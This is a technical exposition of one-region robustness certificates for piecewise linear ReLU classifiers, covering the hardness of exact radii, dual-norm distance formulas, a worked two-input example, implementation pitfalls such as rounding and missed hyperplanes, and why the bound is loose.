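# Robustness certificates from a single linear region of a piecewise linear network, and how loose they are

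## What is certified, and why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A robustness certificate for a neural network classifier is a radius around one input, with a proof that no change smaller than that radius alters the predicted label. Interest in these certificates grew out of the discovery that even very accurate image classifiers often switch to a wrong label, with high confidence, when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

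One family of certificates applies to networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Such a network divides its input space into flat-sided pieces and computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each one. Around a typical input, it therefore behaves exactly like a linear classifier up to the edge of the piece, and a linear classifier's safe radius, the distance to the nearest label change, has a closed formula. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) and *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) both certify the smaller of two distances: to the edge of the piece, and to the nearest label change that the affine function predicts. This radius takes little computation but is often very conservative, because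 it cannot extend past the edge of the piece, which can be much closer to the input than the network's nearest label change.

### The exact radius and its bounds

Suppose a classifier gives each of K classes a score, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest one. Let c be the class it predicts at the input x. The exact radius at x is the smallest distance, in a chosen norm, from x to a point where the predicted label changes. Croce and colleagues write this as a minimisation over perturbations δ:

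minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f_l(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for at least one class l ≠ c.

The difference f_c − f_l is the margin of class c over class l. The label stays c as long as every margin is positive, and with two classes there is only one margin.

The norm determines how the size of a change is measured. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Croce and colleagues also allow a constraint that x + δ be a legitimate input, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Dropping that constraint cannot increase the radius, because the minimum is then taken over a larger set of points. A lower bound on the unconstrained radius is therefore also a lower bound on the constrained one.

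An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If it finds a point with a different label, the distance to that point is an upper bound on the exact radius. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is a proven lower bound on the exact radius, so no attack can find an adversarial example closer than that bound.

Singla and Feizi stress this difference because researchers would propose a defence, report how large a perturbation the known attacks needed to defeat it, and then see a stronger attack succeed with a smaller one. An upper bound can therefore overstate a network's robustness by an unknown amount. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) discusses the CLEVER score, which uses extreme value statistics to estimate a lower bound. The estimate came close to the exact radius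 in the paper's experiments, but it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

### Why nobody simply computes the exact radius

Ideally, we would solve the minimisation exactly and not need bounds. A solver that decides whether any point within distance r of x has a different label would be enough, because binary search on r would then find the radius to any precision.

For ReLU networks this question is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved the result in *Reluplex* for the general question of whether some input satisfying a list of linear constraints gives an output satisfying another list. They translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment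 of true/false variables makes every clause in a set true, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three terms, each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so one ReLU suffices for each clause. The clause outputs add up to the number of true clauses, so the formula has a solution exactly when this sum can equal the total number of clauses.

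The original NP-completeness proof, in *Reluplex*, has a gap and an error. It uses the input that violates the property as the short proof of a "yes" answer, but inputs are real numbers, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a real number need not have a short description. The step that is meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also fails as printed, because it only requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, and x = 1/2 satisfies this with a value of 0. The conclusion still holds. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both halves of the proof and showed that the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output.

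The problem remains hard in the worst case even when the input set is a small ball around a data point. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on every input set that contains an open set, which includes any ball of positive radius.

Approximating the radius is also hard, at least in ℓ1. Weng and colleagues show this by encoding the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. In the simple version of their construction, the network has one input per set (1 if chosen, 0 if not) and one hidden neuron per element, which outputs 1 once a chosen set contains that element. The network's output is positive only when the chosen sets cover every element, so the ℓ1 distance from the all-zero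 input to the nearest input with a positive output is the size of the smallest cover. Real-valued inputs require extra neurons that respond only when a coordinate is nearly 1. Because set cover is hard to approximate, the radius is too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, for every network with n neurons, a lower bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the exact ℓ1 radius. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, but this figure is only indicative because the theorem concerns growth with n.

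These are worst-case results about networks that could be constructed, and trained networks may be easier to handle. On small trained networks, the certificates of Weng and colleagues were within a factor of two to three of the exact radii that the Reluplex solver found, and were computed more than 10,000 times faster. But exact solving was slow in practice too, and they report that Reluplex could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons. This created demand for lower bounds that are quick to compute and still tight enough to use.

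### Activation patterns and activation regions

One-region certificates depend on an idea from the repair of the NP-completeness proof. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, replaces the offending input with a list that records which linear piece each neuron is using. A ReLU neuron is either on, and returns its argument, or off, and returns 0. Given the list, every remaining condition is a linear inequality, so linear programming can quickly determine whether a suitable input exists. (Wurm's argument needs a norm whose balls have flat faces, so it covers ℓ1 and ℓ∞ but not ℓ2. The ℓ2 problem is no easier, since Wurm also reduces the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions to it.) The problem is easy for any one list, but n neurons have 2ⁿ possible lists, so the difficulty lies in choosing among them.

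The list is the activation pattern: the record of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off at an input. The activation region of a pattern is the set of all inputs that produce it. Fixing the pattern removes the non-linearity, which is easiest to see with one hidden layer. Write the network as

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Everywhere in the region, ReLU(W₁x + b₁) equals D(W₁x + b₁). Substituting gives

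f(x) = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂),

an affine function whose coefficients come straight from the weights. The region itself follows from the same pattern. If neuron i has weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ, being on means wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ 0 and being off means wᵢ·x + bᵢ < 0. Each is a half-space, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden neuron.

Deeper networks work the same way, layer by layer. As long as the first layer's pattern stays fixed, its outputs are affine in x, so the argument of each second-layer neuron is also affine in x, and its on/off condition is again a half-space. Repeating this up to the last hidden layer shows that every neuron has an argument of the form V_j·x + a_j, in the notation of Croce and colleagues, and contributes one half-space. However, a second-layer neuron's boundary is only straight inside the current region. The coefficients V_j change across a first-layer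 boundary, so the second-layer boundary bends there, which is why *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) calls such boundaries bent hyperplanes.

An intersection of half-spaces is convex, and most of the literature calls it a polytope even when it is unbounded. Usually, many of the half-spaces are redundant because others imply them, so the region has fewer faces than the network has neurons.

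Many authors call an activation region a "linear region", but definitions of that term differ, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) collects several. One natural definition is a maximal connected set on which the network computes a single affine function. Such a set can contain several activation regions and need not be convex. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats the two notions as the same for all weights outside a set of measure zero. That looks slightly too strong for deep networks. If every neuron in some later layer is off across a stretch of input space, the output is constant there whatever the earlier neurons do, and a slight change to the weights need not alter that. The certificates use activation regions, so where the two notions differ, a certificate may stop at a boundary across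 which the network's affine function stays the same.

2ⁿ is only an upper bound on the number of regions, because many activation patterns occur at no input. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, for d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(hd). With two inputs and one hidden layer, that is n², which is manageable. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, the exponent is at least 784. They also show that, under the standard conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time, checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible verification algorithm in the worst case.

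### Which layers keep the network piecewise linear

The argument requires only that each layer be affine or have finitely many affine pieces defined by linear inequalities. Convolution qualifies because it is a linear map with shared weights, and average pooling is also linear. A skip connection adds two piecewise linear functions, and their sum is piecewise linear. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope where ReLU would return 0, so D contains that slope in place of 0 and the half-spaces do not change. For max-pooling, the pattern must also record which entry of each pooling window is the largest. Within a region, that entry must be at least as large as every other entry in its window, which gives one half-space per comparison. Croce and colleagues include convolutional and residual networks, with max- or sum-pooling, in the scope of their method.

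Softmax attention, the core of the transformer architecture, is not piecewise linear. Its weights are ratios of exponentials that depend on the input, and the layer multiplies them by other quantities that also depend on the input. GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and common in the same models, is not exactly linear on any interval, though it approaches a straight line as its input goes to positive or negative infinity. A network with either has no activation regions in the sense above, so the one-region method cannot be applied to it.

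### The distance from a point to a hyperplane

Inside a region, the points where a neuron switches form a hyperplane, as do the points where the affine function gives two classes the same score. So the method needs only one formula, the distance from x to a hyperplane w·z + b = 0.

Let δ = z − x be the step from x to a point on the hyperplane. Then w·δ = −(w·x + b), so the step has to change the value of w·x by a fixed amount. Hölder's inequality limits how much a step of a given length can achieve: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. Rearranging gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, and a step in the right direction attains equality. The distance is therefore

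|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

In ℓ2, the dual norm is also ℓ2, and the shortest step runs along w, perpendicular to the hyperplane. In ℓ∞, the dual is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights, because the shortest step moves every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that brings the point closer to the hyperplane. In ℓ1, the dual is ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight, and the shortest step changes only the coordinate with that weight.

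The distance from the origin to the line 2x₁ + 4x₂ = 13 depends on the norm. The ℓ2 distance is 13/√20 ≈ 2.91, reached at (1.3, 2.6). The ℓ∞ distance is 13/6 ≈ 2.17, reached at (13/6, 13/6), and the ℓ1 distance is 13/4 = 3.25, reached at (0, 3.25). The gap widens with dimension. For a 784-pixel image and weights of equal magnitude, the ℓ∞ distance is √784 = 28 times smaller than the ℓ2 distance, so we can infer little about the radius in one norm from the radius in another.

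### An example network

A network small enough to draw shows all of this at once. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2), h₃ = ReLU(6 − x₁).

There are two classes, and the margin of the predicted class over the other is

g = h₃ − h₁ − 4h₂ − 2.

The test point is the origin, where h₁ and h₂ are off, h₃ = 6, and g = 4. The label changes when g reaches 0.

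Three neurons allow eight patterns, but h₁ and h₃ cannot both be off, since that would require x₁ to be below 1 and above 6 at once. Six regions remain. Two of them lie beyond x₁ = 6, and the other four surround the origin:

| Region | Where | Neurons on | Margin g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ below 1, x₂ below 2 | h₃ | 4 − x₁ |
| B | x₁ above 1, x₂ below 2 | h₁, h₃ | 5 − 2x₁ |
| C | x₁ below 1, x₂ above 2 | h₂, h₃ | 12 − x₁ − 4x₂ |
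| D | x₁ above 1, x₂ above 2 | h₁, h₂, h₃ | 13 − 2x₁ − 4x₂ |

The origin lies in A, which the three neurons define by the half-spaces x₁ < 1, x₂ < 2 and x₁ ≤ 6. The last is redundant, so A is a corner of the plane with two faces, unbounded to the left and below. The margins agree along the shared borders (at x₁ = 1 both A and B give 3), but their slopes differ. Moving right from the origin reduces the margin by one unit per unit of distance in A and by two in B, because h₁ is active in B.

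The exact ℓ2 radius is 2.5, reached at (2.5, 0) in region B. An attack that found (3, 0), where g = −1, would prove only that this radius is at most 3. The exact ℓ∞ radius is smaller, at 13/6, and the nearest label change is in region D. The margin never rises as x₁ or x₂ grows, so on any square centred on the origin it is lowest at the upper right corner. As the square grows, that corner first reaches g = 0 at (13/6, 13/6), on the line 2x₁ + 4x₂ = 13.

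## Computing a certificate from one linear region

Finding the example network's exact radii required inspecting every region around the origin, but the one-region certificate needs only region A. It compares two distances. The region-boundary distance, d_B, is the distance from the input to the nearest face of its activation region. The decision-plane distance, d_D, is the distance from the input to the nearest decision hyperplane of the region's affine function when that function is extended over the whole input space.

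### From a forward pass to a list of hyperplanes

Singla and Feizi compute everything required for the certificate in one loop over the layers of a fully connected network. The loop maintains a matrix C and a vector d such that Cx + d gives the current layer's pre-activations (the inputs to its ReLUs) for every x in the region.

1. Set C to the first layer's weights and d to its biases.
2. Compute the layer's pre-activations at x and record which neurons are on.
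3. Store each row of C with its entry of d. The neuron switches where this affine expression is 0. For neurons that are off, flip the sign, so that the region consists of the points where every stored expression is at least 0.
4. Set the rows of C and d that belong to off neurons to zero, multiply both by the next layer's weights, and add the next layer's biases to d. Return to step 2, or stop if the next layer is the output.

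At the end, C and d hold the affine function that gives the class scores.

At the origin of the example network, the pre-activations are −1, −2 and 6, so only the third neuron is on. The stored expressions 1 − x₁, 2 − x₂ and 6 − x₁ describe the three half-spaces of region A. Step 4 keeps only the third row, 6 − x₁, and the output layer turns it into the margin 4 − x₁.

The rows of C are the gradients of the pre-activations with respect to the input, so automatic differentiation could also compute them. But each backward pass yields only one gradient, so a layer of 1,024 neurons would need 1,024 passes. The loop computes all of the layer's gradients together.

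Croce and colleagues call the extra computation a small overhead on an ordinary forward pass. That description is fair for running time on parallel hardware, but less so for the amount of arithmetic. A forward pass multiplies each weight matrix by one vector, while step 4 multiplies it by a matrix with one column per input coordinate. With 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten classes, the forward pass takes about 2.9 million multiplications and the loop takes up to about 1.65 billion.

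### The two distances

Each distance is a minimum of point-to-hyperplane distances. Let V_j·x + a_j be the pre-activation of hidden neuron j, where j runs over every neuron in every hidden layer, and let ‖·‖_q be the dual of the norm in which the certificate measures distance. Then

d_B(x) = min over j of |V_j·x + a_j| / ‖V_j‖_q.

The numerator is the size of the pre-activation, which the forward pass has already computed. For the decision planes, let U_s be the row of the final matrix C that belongs to class s, and let c be the predicted class. Then

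d_D(x) = min over s ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖U_c − U_s‖_q.

If V_j is all zeros, the neuron's pre-activation is constant across the region, so there is no hyperplane to cross and the neuron is left out of the minimum. A rival class with U_s = U_c is left out for the same reason.

In the example, the three neurons switch at distances 1, 2 and 6 from the origin, so d_B = 1. The decision plane of the margin 4 − x₁ is the line x₁ = 4, so d_D = 4. These distances are the same in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because each normal vector has a single nonzero entry of size 1.

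The formula for d_B includes every neuron's hyperplane, although many of them contain no facet of the region (a face of dimension one less than the input space). One example is the line x₁ = 6, which lies behind x₁ = 1 as seen from x. Removing these hyperplanes would take a linear program for each neuron, and it is unnecessary because they cannot affect the result. Let r be the smallest distance from x to any of the hyperplanes. A point closer than r has crossed no hyperplane, so it lies in the region. The nearest point on the nearest hyperplane is at distance r and has crossed no other hyperplane, so it lies on the region's boundary. The distance to the boundary is therefore r.

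This argument also holds for deep networks, although a deeper neuron's hyperplane is valid only inside the current region. Every point closer than r to the input is inside that region, so the calculation never uses the part of a hyperplane outside it.

### Why the smaller distance is a certificate

Croce and colleagues prove a theorem with two cases:

- If d_B ≤ d_D, the exact radius is at least d_B.
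- If d_D ≤ d_B, the exact radius equals d_D.

In the first case, any point closer to x than d_B lies in the activation region, so the network's scores there equal those of the affine function. Such a point is also closer to x than d_D, and within that distance no other class's affine score reaches that of c. The label is therefore still c.

In the second case, the same reasoning shows that no point closer than d_D has a different label. To show that the label does change at d_D, let p be the nearest point on the nearest decision hyperplane. Its distance from x is d_D, which is at most d_B, so p is inside the region or on its boundary. Because the network is continuous, the affine function also gives the network's scores on the boundary. A rival class therefore ties with c at p, and the exact radius is d_D.

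The second case gives the exact radius, which is NP-hard to compute in general, and we can recognise this case by comparing two computed numbers. The point (2, 0) in the example network falls into this case. It lies in region B, where the margin is 5 − 2x₁. The nearest switching line is x₁ = 1, so d_B = 1, and the decision line is x₁ = 2.5, so d_D = 0.5. The exact radius is therefore 0.5, and no other region needs checking. With ordinary training, few inputs fall into this case.

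The origin falls into the first case. Its certificate is 1, while the exact ℓ2 radius is 2.5. Here d_D = 4 is not a valid bound, because the affine function 4 − x₁ stops describing the network at x₁ = 1. Reporting d_D alone would give a false guarantee, since the label is different at (3, 0), which is 3 away.

A proposition in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) makes this mistake. It gives |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ as the distance from any interior point of a region to the part of the decision boundary inside that region. At the origin, the formula gives 4, but region A contains no decision boundary. The formula holds only if the nearest point on the hyperplane belongs to the region, which d_D ≤ d_B guarantees.

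*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the Euclidean distance degree, a notion from algebraic geometry, to describe how simple the problem is within one region. The degree counts the candidates, including complex-valued ones, for the point on a surface nearest to a typical starting point. A hyperplane has only one candidate, while a curved decision boundary can have many.

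### Singla and Feizi's two certificates

The "simplex certificate" of Singla and Feizi, min(d_min, P_min), is the same quantity in ℓ2. Their P_min is our d_B, the smallest distance to a face of the region, and their d_min is our d_D, the smallest distance to a decision boundary of the affine function. Despite the name, the region does not have to be a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent).

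Their proof, however, divides the cases by whether the closest adversarial example lies inside or outside the region. An example inside is at least d_min away, and one outside is at least P_min away. They don't know in advance which case holds, so they take the smaller distance and claim only a lower bound. Croce and colleagues instead compare the two distances, which identifies the inputs where the bound is exact.

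Singla and Feizi also propose a "decision boundary certificate" for networks with one hidden layer. The nearest label change has some activation pattern and lies on the decision hyperplane that goes with it. The pattern is unknown, but the smallest distance from x to the decision hyperplane of any pattern must be a lower bound. With N hidden neurons there are 2ᴺ patterns, so they simplify the minimisation in two ways, each of which can only lower the result:

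- They replace the denominator, which depends on the pattern, with a number at least as large for every pattern. This is ‖W₂,ⱼ − W₂,ₖ‖₂ ‖W₁‖₂, where W₂,ⱼ and W₂,ₖ are the output weights of the two classes and ‖W₁‖₂ is the largest factor by which the first layer's weights can lengthen a vector.
- They let each neuron's on/off value θᵢ be any number between 0 and 1. The expression inside the numerator's absolute value is linear in these values, so the minimisation becomes a convex problem.

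In deeper networks, the values for different layers multiply each other, and the problem is no longer convex.

On the example network, this certificate is 0 at the origin, so it guarantees nothing there, while the one-region certificate is 1. It is 0 because the numerator, |θ₁ + 8θ₂ + 6θ₃ − 2|, is 0 when θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and θ₃ = 1/3. The minimisation includes patterns that no input near the origin has, and fractional patterns that no input has anywhere. If any of these patterns produces a tie, the certificate drops to 0, and a large hidden layer has many patterns that could.

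Singla and Feizi compared the two certificates on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using a network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained to tell digits above 5 from digits below 5. The simplex certificate was significantly larger in all of their examples. Both certificates were smaller than the distances found by two attacks, DeepFool and iterative FGSM, and so was the simplex certificate on a ten-class network with two hidden layers. They call this a partial validation of their bounds, but it is weak because a certificate could exceed the exact radius and still be smaller than an attack's distance.

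### Running time

Singla and Feizi compare their running times with those of Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN-Ada, three methods that bound the network over a whole ball around the input. All times are in seconds. The CIFAR networks classify small colour photographs.

| Network | One-region certificate | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | CROWN-Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.0037 | 0.732 | 1.060 | 1.260 |
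| MNIST, 4 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.0063 | 1.790 | 2.580 | 3.520 |
| CIFAR, 7 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.0387 | 12.70 | 20.90 | 20.70 |

The ratios run from about 200 to 560, but Singla and Feizi claim only an order of magnitude. That caution is sensible because they took the other methods' times from the papers that introduced them, so differences in hardware and implementation could account for an unknown part of the gap.

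The loop's running time should grow with the number of inputs times the number of weight matrices between hidden layers, and the reported times are consistent with this. From the smallest network to the CIFAR network, which has 3,072 inputs, that product grows by a factor of 11.8 and the measured time by a factor of 10.5.

Croce and colleagues timed their method against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small adversarial perturbation by numerical optimisation. On German traffic signs, with a one-hidden-layer network they had trained to have large regions, the attack took 16,327 seconds and their method took 1,701, or roughly 0.13 seconds for each of the 12,630 test images. The attack's time depends heavily on its settings, which here allowed 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each.

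### Taking the pixel range into account

The nearest point on a hyperplane may not be a legitimate image. If only legitimate images count, each distance becomes the solution of

minimise ‖z − x‖ subject to w·z + b = 0 and 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

The distance from x to the nearest point on the hyperplane w·z + b = 0 with every pixel in its permitted range has no closed formula, but finding it is a convex problem whose dual has only one variable. The dual replaces constraints with weights on their violations, and here only the hyperplane equation needs a weight. In ℓ2, we can find the nearest point by moving from x by t·w, clipping every pixel to its permitted range, and adjusting t until the result z lies on the hyperplane. Since w·z never falls as t rises, bisection finds the right t.

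The line 2x₁ + 4x₂ = 13 from the example network illustrates this when each input is limited to the range 0 to 2.2. Without those limits, the point on the line nearest the origin is (1.3, 2.6), at t = 0.65. Its second coordinate is too large, so it is reduced to 2.2 and t rises to 1.05, which gives (2.1, 2.2). The distance increases from 2.91 to 3.04. If the range ended at 2, no permitted point would lie on the line, so the line would not limit the certificate.

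Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave fast ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ solvers for the smallest change that reaches a hyperplane without leaving the box of permitted inputs. They designed the solvers for attacks, which usually ignored the box and clipped the finished image. The attack in Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) solves the same problem, but when the hyperplane misses the box, it moves to the corner nearest the hyperplane. Anyone who reuses that code for certification has to treat this case separately. The distance to the corner is a safe lower bound but not an exact radius, because the label does not change there.

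The theorem still holds with these limits because the box is convex. A straight path from x to any legitimate image stays inside the box, so if the path leaves the activation region, it crosses one of the hyperplanes at a legitimate point.

Solving this problem for every neuron would be slow, so Croce and colleagues avoid most of the work by sorting. They first use the closed formula to compute every unconstrained distance, which is a lower bound on the corresponding constrained distance. They then solve the constrained problems in ascending order of these bounds and stop once the smallest constrained distance so far is below the next bound. Suppose the unconstrained distances are 2, 3 and 7, and the limits raise the first two to 4 and 3.5. The third constrained distance is at least 7, so the minimum is 3.5 and the third problem does not need solving.

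In their experiments, the limits raised the lower bounds by 20% on average and sometimes turned a lower bound into an exact radius.

### Errors in implementation

Comparing certificates with an attack will not catch every programming error. One-region certificates are often so far below the exact radius that a faulty one can be several times too large and still pass. At the origin of the example network, a program that returned 2 instead of 1 would still give a correct lower bound on the ℓ2 radius, though without a valid proof.

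Testing the two distances directly is better. Within d_B of the input, the activation pattern must not change and the affine function must match the network. Just beyond the nearest hyperplane, the corresponding neuron must switch. Random test points work poorly for this in high dimensions. With 784 inputs, a random step of length r typically moves only about r/28 along any given direction, so it rarely reaches a hyperplane that the program has missed. Steps along the gradients of individual pre-activations work much better, provided the gradients come from automatic differentiation rather than the code under test.

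Test inputs with a known answer also help check certificates. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) builds them by choosing a point on the decision boundary and placing the test input at a set distance from it. Any certificate larger than that distance must be wrong. The paper uses polynomial networks, but the same construction works for ReLU networks.

**The wrong dual norm.** An ℓ∞ certificate that divides by the ℓ2 norm of the weights instead of their ℓ1 norm can be up to 28 times too large for a 784-pixel image. This kind of error does not show up at the origin of the example network, where all norms agree, but it does at the point (2, 2.2). That point lies in region D, where the margin is 13 − 2x₁ − 4x₂, which equals 0.2 at the point. The correct ℓ∞ value of d_D is 0.2/6 ≈ 0.033, which is below d_B = 0.2 and therefore exact. Dividing by the largest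 weight instead gives 0.05, which is too large because the label has already changed at (2.04, 2.24), 0.04 away.

**Missing hyperplanes.** Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer with the neuron ReLU(h₃ − 5.5). In region A, its pre-activation is 0.5 − x₁, so it switches at x₁ = 0.5. A program that collected hyperplanes only from the first layer would return d_B = 1 instead of 0.5. The affine function would differ from the network between 0.5 and 1.

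A program can also miss the hyperplanes that max-pooling layers add. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* counts k(k − 1)/2 hyperplanes where two entries tie for a maximum over k entries. Only the k − 1 ties with the entry that is largest at x matter for the region around x, so a two-by-two window adds three hyperplanes.

A related error is to divide by the norm of a deeper neuron's own weights instead of the norm of V_j. This gives the distance to the neuron's hyperplane in the space of the previous layer's outputs. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures this distance for a different purpose. This distance is not a certificate for the input. If the earlier layers stretch distances tenfold, a distance of 1 in the output space may correspond to a change of only 0.1 in the input.

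**Pre-activations at or near zero.** If a pre-activation is exactly 0, the input lies on a hyperplane and the certificate is 0, which is useless. This can happen, for example, when a convolution filter with no bias is applied to an all-black patch of an image. Skipping neurons whose pre-activation is within some tolerance of 0 can give a false certificate. In the example network, the first neuron's pre-activation is 0 at the point (1, 0). Skipping this neuron and treating it as off gives d_B = 2 and d_D = 3, so the program would certify a radius of 2, but the label changes at (2.5, 0), which is 1.5 away.

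**Rounding.** The formulas assume real numbers, but computers round. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked the formula |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ on linear classifiers, for which it is exact in real arithmetic. They moved from the input towards the decision plane by the computed radius, then searched many neighbouring floating-point values for a label change inside that radius. On random classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the success rate levelled off at about 50%. Some attacks succeeded because the computed length of the perturbation had also been rounded down. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on that length, the rate was about 5%. For linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, the highest rates were 23.24% without the bound and 0.16% with it.

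The errors are often tiny. In one MNIST example, the computed radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place. But subtracting a small constant from every radius does not guarantee a valid certificate, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which subtracting 0.1 was not enough, and with extreme values they produced errors of around 1,000.

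They recommend rounded interval arithmetic instead. Every operation returns an interval guaranteed to contain the true result, and the certificate is the lower end of the final interval. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. For a one-region certificate, the whole loop has to run on intervals, since rounding also affects C and d. Intervals also handle pre-activations near zero, because if the interval for a pre-activation contains 0, the lower end of its absolute value is 0, and so is the certificate.

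Very small weights can cause a much larger error. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a one-input network with weights of about ±10⁻³⁸, for which an existing certifier calculated that the margin could not change. A one-region certificate has the same weakness, because squaring such weights gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the computed ℓ2 norm 0 and the distance infinite. A program that leaves out hyperplanes with zero weights should therefore check whether the weights themselves are zero, rather than whether their computed norm is.

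Interval arithmetic in the certifier accounts for the certifier's rounding but not the deployed network's. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out that rounding can shift a network's output by a fixed amount, however close two inputs are. The running program is therefore not exactly affine even inside one region, and rounding can decide the label when two class scores are nearly equal. To cover the program as it runs, a certificate must also ensure that the margin exceeds a bound on the network's rounding error throughout the certified ball.

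## Why the one-region bound is often far below the true distance

At the origin of the example network, the one-region certificate is 1 and the exact ℓ2 radius is 2.5. The gap can be much wider in trained networks. Part of the gap arises because a network bends in many places where its label does not change. The certificate also depends on the hidden neuron that switches nearest the input, which may have no effect on the output, and a large network has many neurons that could switch close to the input.

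### Bends without a label change

The certificate at the origin ends at x₁ = 1, where the margin starts to fall twice as fast. The margin there is still 3, so it takes another 1.5 units of distance to reach zero. The formula for d_B does not include the margin, so a bend limits d_B equally whether or not the label is about to change.

How much this costs depends on where the input lies, as four points in the example network show (all distances are ℓ2):

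| Point | d_B | d_D | Certificate | Exact radius | Exact radius ÷ certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1.1, 4) | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.1 | 1.24 | 12 |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 16 |

The points (0, 0) and (0.9, 0) lie in the same region, which has infinite area, but the bound is still small for an input near the region's edge. In high dimensions, inputs are usually near an edge. For example, in a 784-dimensional cube, the average distance from a random point to the surface is 1/785 of the distance from the centre to the surface.

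The point (1.1, 4) lies beyond the decision boundary, where the network predicts the other class. The nearest point on its decision plane is (0.58, 2.96), which is in region C, where the margin is −0.42 and the label has not changed. At (1.1, 4), d_D is smaller than the exact radius, while at the origin it is larger. So when d_B is smaller than d_D, d_D is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the exact radius.

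Along a path between two inputs, neurons in a trained network switch on or off far more often than the predicted label changes. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) counted these switches along straight segments between held-out cases from a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per case. Their main network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. A segment between two malignant cases crossed about 46 switches before training and roughly 35 after (24% fewer). A segment between a malignant and a benign case crossed about 71 before training and roughly 84 after (19% more), although moving from one class to the other requires only one label change.

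Training moved bends from within each class to between classes, which should help the certificate. But a reduction of a quarter is small compared with the gaps between the bound and the true distance, and it came mostly from deeper layers. In a network with three hidden layers, switches between malignant cases fell by 48.5% in the third layer but only 7.7% in the first. Since d_B is a minimum over all layers, bends from first-layer neurons can keep it small even if those from deeper layers move away.

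### A minimum over every hidden neuron

In the example network, d_B at the origin is the smallest of only three distances. In a network with a thousand neurons, most may switch far from the input, but d_B depends only on the one that switches closest to it.

A simple model gives the size of this effect. Suppose the N distances are independent and each has probability density p at zero. The chance that a given neuron switches within a small distance t is about pt, so the chance that none of them does is about (1 − pt)^N, or e^(−Npt). Integrating this over t gives the expected minimum:

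expected d_B ≈ 1/(Np).

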